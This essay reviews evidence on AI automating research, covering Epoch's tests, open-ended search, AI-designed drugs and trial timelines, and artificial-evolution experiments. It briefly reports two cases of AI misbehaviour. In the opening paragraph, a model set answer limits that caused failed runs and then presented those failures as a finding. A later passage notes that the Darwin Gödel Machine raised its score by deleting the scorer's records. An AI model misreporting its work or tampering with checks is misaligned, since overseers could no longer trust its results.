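Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in October met, on average, 65% of the criteria for human work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

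The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test by asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result relies on only one technique for comparison, but it fits what Epoch found on its other tasks.

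Advocates can fairly cite these results. An archive keeps unusual ideas available and makes a search return to them, which is a sensible approach when a model sticks to its first idea. But nobody has yet shown that this approach works on tasks like Epoch's.

An experiment with large numbers of agents gives some reason for doubt. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, spent twelve weeks posting studies to a shared server and reviewing one another's work. They wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. They checked results well when they could run the code, but they produced few new ideas. The shared server was a kind of archive, so storing earlier work was evidently not enough to produce many new ideas. A system that deliberately favoured unusual studies might have done better.

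The problem may also lie in the scoring. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports that when researchers used automated search to design AI agents, noisy tests led every search method to choose designs that did worse than a simple majority vote. Scores in open-ended research would usually be even noisier. Epoch could test the advocates' idea by giving one model the same research tasks and budget with and without an archive, and having people grade the results without knowing which are which.

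### Why a cheap checker matters

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic checker, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of checker strongly affected its results. If it tried 5,000 programs for 100 seconds each, the run would take about 139 hours on one processor, or about 7 hours on twenty. If each trial instead took three months to make and test a new material, 5,000 trials would take 1,250 years of laboratory work. A company could run many trials at once, but it would have to pay for all of them.

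Proofs are also easy to check once they are written in a formal language. OpenAI supplied complete certificates from Lean, a program that checks proofs, for 42% of its October results. Leech and colleagues note that three proofs had already been withdrawn when they wrote and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Checking matters even more for very long proofs. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of a major result in quantum theory while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished.

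In experimental science, a computer simulation can sometimes serve as the checker. Researchers could let AlphaEvolve try thousands of designs in a simulator and then test the best few in a laboratory. But a search may also exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by removing the scoring program's records. Simulators are most useful where scientists already understand the subject well, and many important questions in biology are poorly understood.

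Stronger models would help more in these fields than larger archives. AlphaEvolve used thousands of attempts where FunSearch used millions, partly because its language models were better. If a search needed only dozens of attempts, researchers could test them with real experiments. An archive that small could still be useful, but more as a record of what had been tried than as a population to evolve.

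Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, identify a deeper difficulty. Some of the greatest advances in science are new concepts, such as entropy or the gene, and no existing test can measure their full value when they first appear. Cao and Yang try to define a valuable new concept $\pi$. Let $L(\pi)$ be the length of its definition and $F$ a family of tasks. For each task $f$, let $S(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution that a search with a fixed budget can find without the concept, and $S_\pi(f)$ the length with it. The concept has to repay the cost of defining it:

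$$L(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}S_\pi(f)<\sum_{f\in F}S(f)$$

Suppose ten 100-line computer programs all contain the same 40-line routine. Writing the routine once and calling it with a single line in each program reduces the total from 1,000 lines to 40 + 10 × 61 = 650.

Cao and Yang also require the concept to make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable. They count the solution to an unsolvable task as infinitely long, so the right-hand side becomes infinite and the inequality no longer tests whether the concept saves anything. The definition works better if the inequality covers only tasks that were solvable before.

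Even with this repair, nobody can calculate the sum for a new concept, because many of the tasks that will make it valuable don't exist yet. Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need populations of explorers that keep apparently useless concepts until someone finds a use for them. This is the most convincing version of the advocates' case for archives, and the 2026 proofs do little to weaken it, since mathematicians had already stated the problems. But an archive can't keep everything, so it still needs some way to guess which apparently useless concepts to keep.

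### Faster mathematics and faster science

Solving mathematical problems does not immediately speed up the rest of science. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to become useful once people or other AI systems understand them.

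More output can also be a poor guide to progress. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the number of new mathematics papers has doubled in less than a year in some areas, but that their value is hard to measure. Output and value are easier to compare in computer security, where databases of known software flaws have grown much faster than databases of flaws that attackers have exploited.

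AI may also be narrowing what scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.6% with the adoption of AI, as researchers moved towards areas that already had plenty of data. Some of the gap in papers and citations may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The study mostly covers years before AI could run research projects by itself, so later systems could have a different effect.

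Cao and Yang cite more recent evidence that ideas from language models are narrower than people's and mostly recombine existing ones. An open-ended search that rewarded unfamiliar questions could in principle lead to broader and more original ideas. AlphaEvolve does not have this effect, because it can only work on questions that somebody already knows how to score.

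## Would this research bring cures for disease?

Medicine has few of the quick, cheap checks that have helped AI so much in mathematics, and doctors may need years to learn whether a drug helps people. AI has shortened the early stages of drug development, and one AI-designed drug did well in a small trial. But no AI-discovered drug has full approval in the United States, and the developers behind the leading results don't credit open-ended search for them.

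### What the advocates promise

Clune wrote in 2026 that superintelligence "could give us the ability to cure all diseases". He doesn't say when this might happen or which obstacles superintelligence would remove.

In 2019 Clune had made a much more modest remark, about recognising a new disease from a few examples, which would help doctors diagnose it but wouldn't give them a treatment. An AI that learned so efficiently might partly overcome the shortage of good medical data that Javorsky describes. But it couldn't detect a side effect that affects one person in a thousand by studying ten patients. And an AI built by hand would be just as useful to doctors if it learned as efficiently.

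In *The Eureka Machine*, Socher (2026) predicts a century's worth of breakthroughs in the next decade, and his publisher lists much faster drug development among the results. If AI automated every stage of medical research, people could choose which disease to cure mainly by deciding where to use computing power. This would be possible only if computing power were the scarcest resource. At present, a new drug also needs laboratories, volunteers and time.

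AI companies that don't build their plans around open-ended search promise almost the same thing. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he went further in November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that this was impossible.

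### Discovery is only part of the wait

To develop a new drug, researchers first look for a target, usually a molecule in the body that helps cause the disease. They design a drug that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals, then in people. If regulators approve the drug, a company still has to manufacture it and get it to patients.

Suppose all this takes 12 years, 4 of them for discovery, meaning finding the target and designing the drug. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, those 4 years shrink to 0.4, but the other 8 remain, so the total falls only to 8.4 years. In general, if discovery takes up a fraction $f$ of the original time $T$ and becomes $s$ times faster, the new total is

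$$T'=T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{s}\right)$$

With $T=12$, $f=\tfrac13$ and $s=10$, a tenfold speedup in the laboratory makes the whole process only about 1.4 times faster. Even a superintelligence that designed the drug in an afternoon would save less than five more months.

The formula describes the wait for a single drug. AI could also help researchers discover many more drugs at once, which would produce more cures if there were enough money and volunteers to test them all. Otherwise the extra drugs would have to wait for trials.

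AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, gives general figures for human trials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States:

| Stage | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
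| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat existing treatments, and do any dangers appear in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

The three phases take roughly two to seven years in total. Animal tests, preparation between phases and the FDA's review add to that, so eight years is a reasonable figure for everything after discovery. On that timetable, a drug would have to be ready for testing by late 2028 to win approval within ten years of Amodei's video. Lauterbach's objection is therefore strong unless AI can also change the trials.

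### From target to molecule

The best-documented AI-designed drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and often kills. Many proposed targets for the disease had failed to yield effective treatments. Insilico's software searched a network of known biological relationships and picked out TNIK, an enzyme that helps drive scarring.

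A second kind of AI then designed molecules to block the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the program started from the structure of one region of TNIK and generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with that region. The design also included a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket in the enzyme.

*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that going from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. In the 12-year example, cutting discovery from 4 years to 18 months would reduce the total to 9.5 years. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure and a reported cost of $150,000 both come from the industry itself. Comparing one successful project with an industry average may also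 overstate the AI's contribution, because some projects are easier than others.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico used predictive AI to find the target and generative AI to produce the drug. Neither step requires open-ended search. Some programs for designing molecules borrow from evolution by altering candidates and keeping the best, but they are not open-ended if they stop once they find a suitable drug.

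General-purpose language models have also begun to design proteins, which many modern medicines are made from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that do this through reasoning and ordinary computer code. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), when asked for a small protein that would attach to a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model first suggested two ways the proteins might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and chemical building blocks that would make this possible.

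In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised biology models supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing proteins, reported a 19% success rate, although the two figures come from different experiments.

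The success rate was much higher when the models redesigned proteins that already worked. In a second experiment, 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) bound to their targets (70%), as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies (66%). Redesigning a working protein is an easier problem, but it is useful because companies often want to improve drugs they already have.

Javorsky credits AI's medical successes to specialised tools, not general models. OpenAI's results weaken that argument a little. On MotifBench, a computer test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model passed, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. But GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and the laboratory work on new binding proteins still depended on specialised models.

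An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory that tests 40 designs can expect about four to bind. But to become a drug, a protein that binds in a test tube must also reach the right tissue, survive there long enough to work, and do little harm elsewhere. OpenAI credits the designs to its models' reasoning and code, not to an archive of earlier designs.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, comes closer to open-ended search. Its language-model agents propose hypotheses, rank them in tournaments and refine the best. Researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of its suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. However, many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. The tournaments resemble natural selection, but people chose the system's goal.

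Claude has contributed at an even earlier stage. Mion reports that Claude discovered a molecular machine that may provide a new way to edit genes. If it does, the discovery could help researchers study or treat many diseases, though any resulting treatment would still have to go through the same trials.

### Results in patients

Insilico first tested rentosertib for safety in 78 healthy people. In a Phase 2a trial in China, 71 patients then took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, along with their usual medicines.

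The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The difference, about 119 mL, is larger than the change of about 80 mL that patients generally notice. Some participants had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium, but nobody on the highest dose had a serious side effect that doctors attributed to the drug.

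These are good results from a very small trial. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each group as

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference the trial is trying to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If $\sigma$ were 200 mL, a plausible figure used here only for illustration, detecting a difference of 119 mL would take about 45 patients per group. The trial had about 18. It also lasted only 12 weeks, too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Insilico has planned a second Phase 2a trial, with 60 patients in the United States.

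The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027. Calling it an AI drug is controversial. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and according to AIAIAI.FYI, there is no agreement on how much AI must be involved for a drug to count as an AI drug. Other AI candidates have already failed, one in Phase 1 and another in Phase 2a.

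Success rates matter at least as much as speed. By the FDA's figures, of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3 and only six or seven pass Phase 3. Faster discovery alone would not change those proportions. If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate to 66%, 12 to 14 of the 100 would pass Phase 3, even if no trial ran any faster.

Better targets would probably do the most to raise that rate. A drug can block its target as planned and still fail to help patients, because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. A better scientist could help most by choosing better targets. Rentosertib tests whether AI can do this, since AI chose its target as well as the molecule.

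It is too early to know whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than other drugs. Even if AI raised the Phase 2 success rate from 33% to 50%, a large improvement, researchers would need to compare about 130 AI-designed drugs with 130 others to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to make sure that the AI companies hadn't chosen easier diseases.

### Could a superintelligence shorten the trials?

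Advocates can reply that trials might get shorter. In the 12-year example, halving the eight years after discovery would save four years, slightly more than the 3.6 years saved by making discovery ten times faster. With both changes, a drug would take 4.4 years.

A superintelligence might achieve this by designing drugs that work much better. In the formula above, doubling the benefit cuts the number of patients needed by three-quarters. With the same variation between patients, detecting a benefit of 50 mL takes 256 people in each group, but detecting 100 mL takes 64. Companies could recruit the smaller groups faster, and regulators would have an easier decision.

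The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are the best historical evidence that trials can be quick. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines within a year. Governments provided large sums, companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and the vaccines worked extremely well.

The same case also supports the critics, because designing the vaccine took days while testing it took most of the year, even in an emergency. The trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so researchers would have to wait much longer to learn whether a drug prevents it.

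Rare side effects set another limit. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people taking it to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx0.95$$

A more effective drug does not change this number. For a fatal disease, regulators might reasonably accept the uncertainty and look for rare harms after approval. They would be less likely to do so for a drug that millions of healthy people might take for decades.

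Trials could also finish sooner if doctors measured an early sign of recovery instead of waiting for the final outcome. In the rentosertib trial, blood levels of several substances linked to scarring fell as patients' breathing improved. If such a marker reliably predicted how long patients would live, a trial could last months instead of years. AI could search past medical records for such markers, but researchers would still have to check whether a drug that improves the marker also helps the patient.

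Computer simulation is the most ambitious way to avoid the wait. Socher's publisher promises simulated life-forms "accurate down to the subcellular level". In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said covering the whole Earth in computer chips wouldn't be enough to simulate even a minute of a human's biology. She also described cancer as an especially hard case, because different parts of one tumour can behave differently, the disease changes over time, and it involves the immune system and the blood supply as well as the cancer cells.

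Javorsky may be right about a complete simulation, but medicine might not need one. Forecasters predict the weather without tracking every molecule of air. Javorsky praises programs that compare a new compound with earlier ones to predict whether it will be toxic. Such programs could raise the success rate of human trials by keeping many bad drugs out of them. Replacing the trials would take much more evidence, because researchers would first have to show, for many different drugs, that the simulation matched what happened in real people.

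So far the clearest time savings in trials are in paperwork. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders told investors the company's work with drug makers can cut the time to write trial reports "from months to minutes". That is useful, but it takes months off a process that lasts years. Critics accept this kind of benefit. Javorsky discusses using AI to help run trials and reduce medical bureaucracy in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*.

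### After approval

There is much less evidence that AI has changed what happens after the trials. It can help a company prepare its application, but regulators still need results from patients. It might also find cheaper ways to make complicated drugs, although none of the leading AI-designed drugs has reached the stage where manufacturing cost matters.

A cure also has to reach the people who need it. Tuberculosis has been curable for decades, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Tristan Harris said in his interview with Javorsky that families often hear of new treatments their relatives can't get. A superintelligence could suggest cheaper medicines or better ways to distribute them, but governments and companies would still have to pay for them.

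### What open-ended search could add

Open-ended search might still help with drug discovery by keeping a wide variety of candidates. Suppose a company has ten drugs for the same disease, each with a 7% chance of getting through all three phases. If the drugs are so alike that they succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 7%. If they work in completely different ways, so that one failure says nothing about the others, the chance is

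$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}\approx52\%$$

Real drugs would fall somewhere in between, because some of the same gaps in biological knowledge would affect them all. But the example shows why an archive that keeps the best candidate of each type could be better than a list of the ten highest-scoring candidates, which might all be versions of the same idea. Drug companies already try to develop different backup candidates, so to improve on current practice, an archive would have to produce more useful variety than experienced chemists do. Testing all ten would also cost far more than testing one.

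Protein design would be a good place to try this, since laboratories can already test hundreds of designs in a single experiment. Researchers could compare equally funded searches with and without an archive by counting the targets each one hit and measuring how varied its successful designs were. If the searches with an archive did better, that would support open-ended search as a tool for drug discovery, even if it never led to superintelligence.

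Clune's larger promise depends on superintelligence, which other companies are also trying to build. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that market forces make many of AI's benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks derail everything. If he is right, Recursive would help cure disease mostly by bringing superintelligence sooner. Getting it a year earlier would bring cures forward by about a year at most, and by less if drugs were already waiting for places in trials.

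## Can artificial evolution explain the origins of intelligence?

Only something like an AI-generating algorithm could recreate the origin of intelligence, though other kinds of AI might cure diseases. So far, artificial evolution has helped explain how complex abilities and well-organised networks can arise, but only through experiments on programs far simpler than any animal. Nobody has evolved general intelligence from simple beginnings, so most of what Clune promised in 2019 remains untested.

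Clune hoped that an AI-GA would show which conditions are necessary for intelligence, which are sufficient and which are merely helpful, as well as how likely intelligence is to arise and what other minds are possible. He quoted the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote that people "cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide us with a second" evolving system, and so would have to study artificial ones.

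These questions need very different amounts of evidence. A single success would show that its starting conditions can produce intelligence, and would give people one new mind to study. To show that a condition is necessary, researchers would have to remove it and see many runs fail. Estimating the probability of success also takes many runs. One success in one attempt would rule out only success rates below 5%, with 95% confidence.

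### A complex function in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes a small-scale experiment of this kind. The experiment used Avida, software in which the organisms are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Each organism's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Organisms compete for processing time, and those that get more can copy themselves faster.

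An organism gets extra processing time when it reads strings of zeros and ones and outputs the correct result of a logic function. The researchers rewarded nine such functions. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings match. The instruction set has only one logical operation, NAND, which outputs a 0 only where both inputs are 1. An organism must use NAND at least five times to perform EQU. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processing time by 32, while each of the easiest functions doubled it.

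Every population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor. Fifteen of its 50 instructions copied the genome and the other 35 did nothing. It couldn't perform any of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest. The researchers let each population evolve for the equivalent of about 16,000 ancestral generations, and varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
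|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of withdrawing one or two of the eight simpler rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in all 36 cases, so no particular simpler reward was necessary, and no pair was either. When none of the simpler functions earned anything, EQU never evolved, even though those populations tried nearly twice as many genomes on average. If the true chance had been even 6%, at least one of the 50 would probably have succeeded:

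$$1-(1-0.06)^{50}\approx0.95$$

Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation to do so. In one of them, a mutation destroyed an organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. This supports the idea of stepping stones, since a search that discarded every weaker offspring would have missed these routes to EQU.

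Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, doubted that most real organisms could often take such routes. Suppose the harmful mutation arises at rate $\mu_1$ and reduces fitness by a fraction $s$, and the second mutation, which makes the pair useful, arises at rate $\mu_2$. The harmful mutation survives for about $1/s$ generations, so useful pairs arise at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{\mu_1\mu_2}{s}$$

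A mutation that is useful by itself arises at rate $\mu_1$, so useful pairs arise $\mu_2/s$ times as often. In Avida, each instruction mutates with a probability of 0.0025 when an organism copies it. With $s=0.5$, and if any change to one particular instruction would complete the pair, there would be one useful pair for every 200 useful single mutations. A given letter of human DNA changes about once in 100 million generations, so with the same $s$ there would be one useful pair for every 50 million.

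Barton and Zuidema took a broader interest in the experiment because biologists trying to explain a complex organ need to know which improvements were available along the way, and they can't learn this from population genetics. In Avida the researchers do know, but only because they wrote the table of rewards. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had set up the rewards to favour their result, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer about evolution in general, but it doesn't show that the steps towards a brain were useful in nature, as an explanation of our own intelligence would need to do.

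A later Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, found that organisms can also drive one another to evolve greater complexity. This arrangement is closer to nature, where many of the problems an organism faces come from other living things.

### Why brains might have separate parts

Brains have modules, groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few outside it. Clune worked on the origin of this structure years before he proposed AI-GAs. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved neural networks with and without a penalty for each connection, and found that the penalty led to modules.

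A penalty on connections might favour separate groups of neurons when a task has two independent halves, because separate groups can do the task with much less wiring. Eight neurons can form 28 different pairs, but two separate groups of four can form only 12 in total. Without a penalty, selection does little to remove connections that are useless but harmless. Animals face such a penalty because nerve fibres take up space and use energy.

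*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to networks in which small modules combine into larger ones. Networks evolved without a connection cost didn't become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. Adding the cost made them both modular and hierarchical, and they performed better and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy made them more adaptable even when the researchers controlled for modularity.

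Connection costs are a good candidate for a condition that helps intelligence evolve. The simulations can't show that these costs shaped real brains, because some other pressure might produce the same structure. But they do give biologists a testable prediction: other things being equal, animals with higher connection costs should have more modular brains. Clune and his colleagues obtained these results with small networks, long before anyone could build an AI-GA.

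### Self-replicating programs from random code

Avida begins with an organism that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied how copying might begin. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each string as a program in a tiny language called BFF, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are working instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as one program and separated them again. A program could overwrite itself and its partner, and the researchers did not reward any behaviour.

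In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so few takeovers could have come from a self-copying program present at the start. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

Members of the same Google group have since revised that conclusion. The 2024 team could recognise replicators only after they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests whether an individual program copies itself, and counted how many programs each method tried, on average, before the first replicator appeared:

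| Method | Programs tried |
|---|---|
| Programs run together in pairs, as in 2024 | 5,000,000 |
| New random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| New random strings with the mix of bytes that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| New random strings, about half working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially helpful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

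With a good mix of bytes, new random strings produced a replicator up to 50 times sooner than interaction did. But choosing that mix required knowing which bytes were instructions. With every byte value equally likely, interaction was about six times faster than new random strings and nearly 200 times faster than gradual mutation that changed one byte in 200 each round. Interaction therefore seems to be a reasonable way to search without prior knowledge. It isn't essential for finding the first replicator, but a replicator can't spread without it.

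In another test, Knierim and colleagues limited how much programs could build new sequences from pieces copied earlier. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. The first replicators evidently didn't need to develop from a long series of simpler parts, as EQU did in Avida.

This correction suggests that an AI-GA could also mislead researchers about the conditions for intelligence. The 2024 team had run its experiment thousands of times and could inspect every byte, but it still confused what a replicator needs to spread with what it needs to appear, because it had measured only the spread. Intelligence would be much harder to detect than copying. However, the team could rerun its experiment, which is impossible with the early Earth, and it corrected the mistake within two years.

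Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can in principle express any computation. The shortest replicator they could write in it took 60 bytes, and none arose by chance in billions of executions. None arose in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either. They suspect that the length of the replicators is part of the reason, but they have no general theory of which languages will produce them.

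### Where artificial evolution stops

To get from self-copying to thinking, a simulated world would have to keep producing new things for a very long time, and no system has managed that. According to Hughes and colleagues, the abilities of DeepMind's agent AdA stop becoming much more novel after about a month of training. AdA has 25 billion variations of its tasks to learn from, but even a huge number of variations can offer little new to learn. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. POET has much less room for novelty because its courses vary in only a few ways. Once its walkers can cross every passable course, they have nothing left to learn.

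Language models may help a search get past such plateaus, but they make it unsuitable for studying the origins of intelligence. If the search produced a mind that could plan and reason, those abilities might have come from the human writing the model was trained on rather than from the search itself.

Starting without human knowledge could be extremely expensive. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would take to simulate a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about $10^{25}$. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each simulated second, which gives

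$$10^{25}\times10^{3}\times10^{9}=10^{37}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Their full range, from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, depends mostly on how detailed the simulated neurons are. A computer a million times faster than the best supercomputer of 2012 could do $10^{22}$ operations per second. At the $10^{37}$ figure, that computer would take a million billion years to finish the simulation.

Researchers would not need to copy nature so closely. Much of natural selection acted on traits like metabolism and immune systems, while researchers could select directly for intelligence and set steadily harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say such improvements might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to tell which. A reduction of 10 orders would still leave the task at $10^{27}$ operations per second, far beyond that imagined computer, while a reduction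 of 25 would bring it within reach of a good laptop.

However, each shortcut removes something the experiment might have explained. Clune accepted that researchers might have to supply the basic materials of an AI-GA, such as different types of neuron. If they do, they won't learn how hard neurons were to evolve, and if they also reward intelligence directly, they won't learn why natural selection favoured it. Researchers may therefore learn less from an AI-GA cheap enough to build than Clune hoped.

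### Understanding the conditions without the mechanism

Even a successful AI-GA might be too complicated to explain much. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) compares simulations with ordinary thought experiments. In both, the conclusion follows from the premises, but a reader can trace each step of an ordinary thought experiment, while a simulation can reach its conclusion without anyone seeing why. Beisbart (2021) discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who held that simulations are opaque roughly because people can't know all the computational steps.

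In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock gives the example of a machine that catches tennis balls. Engineers who design one by hand know what each part does because they divided up the problem themselves. An evolutionary program might design a machine that catches just as well, but the engineers would then have to figure out how it works.

Clune expected the same difficulty with an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA). He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," but people might use an AI-GA to create an intelligence and still not understand it. Clune's work on modularity suggests that penalizing connections in the network might partly help, by making the evolved mind easier to separate into parts and study.

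This is a serious problem for researchers who want to know how intelligence works, but less so for those who want to know which conditions it needs. Lenski and colleagues didn't need to know how EQU worked to find that it never evolved without rewards for simpler functions. Similarly, researchers with a working AI-GA could remove competition between agents, or make the simulated world less varied, and see whether intelligence still arose.

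Experiments to find which conditions matter would need many runs. With 50 runs per version, testing ten possible conditions one at a time, plus an unchanged version, would take 550 runs. Because conditions can substitute for one another, as the simpler rewards did in Avida, researchers might also need to test combinations, and testing every combination of ten would take $2^{10}\times50=51{,}200$ runs. Lenski's team could run hundreds of populations because its organisms were tiny. If one run cost as much as training a leading AI model, even 550 would be unaffordable. Each run would also repeat any suffering among the simulated creatures.

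Without knowing the mechanism, researchers also couldn't tell how far their results applied. A gardener who knew that covered seedlings die, but didn't understand photosynthesis, might conclude that mushrooms need light too. Researchers would need to know why a condition mattered in their simulated world before they could say what intelligence requires elsewhere in the universe, as Clune hopes.

Researchers could make some progress on this by disabling parts of evolved minds to see what each part does. Lenski's team took the first genome that performed EQU in one population and disabled its 60 instructions one at a time. EQU needed 35 of them, and 22 of those also served simpler functions, so evolution had built the new ability largely from old parts. A neural network with billions of connections would be far harder to analyse, but researchers could copy it and disable any part of it, which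 they can't do with a human brain.

### What our own existence can tell us

Clune's precedent for an AI-GA is evolution, which proves that intelligence can arise but is much weaker evidence that it is likely to. Shulman and Bostrom compare two universes. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, and in the other it evolves on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. In either universe, everyone who evolves and asks how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it did so on their own planet. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

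They disagree about how to correct for it. The dispute comes down to the factor $k$ in

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{we exist})}{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{we exist})}=k\times\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}$$

where "easy" and "hard" refer to how readily intelligence evolves. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers of our kind. If that means all evolved intelligent beings, every one of them sees a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Then $k=1$, and our existence tells us nothing about the difficulty.

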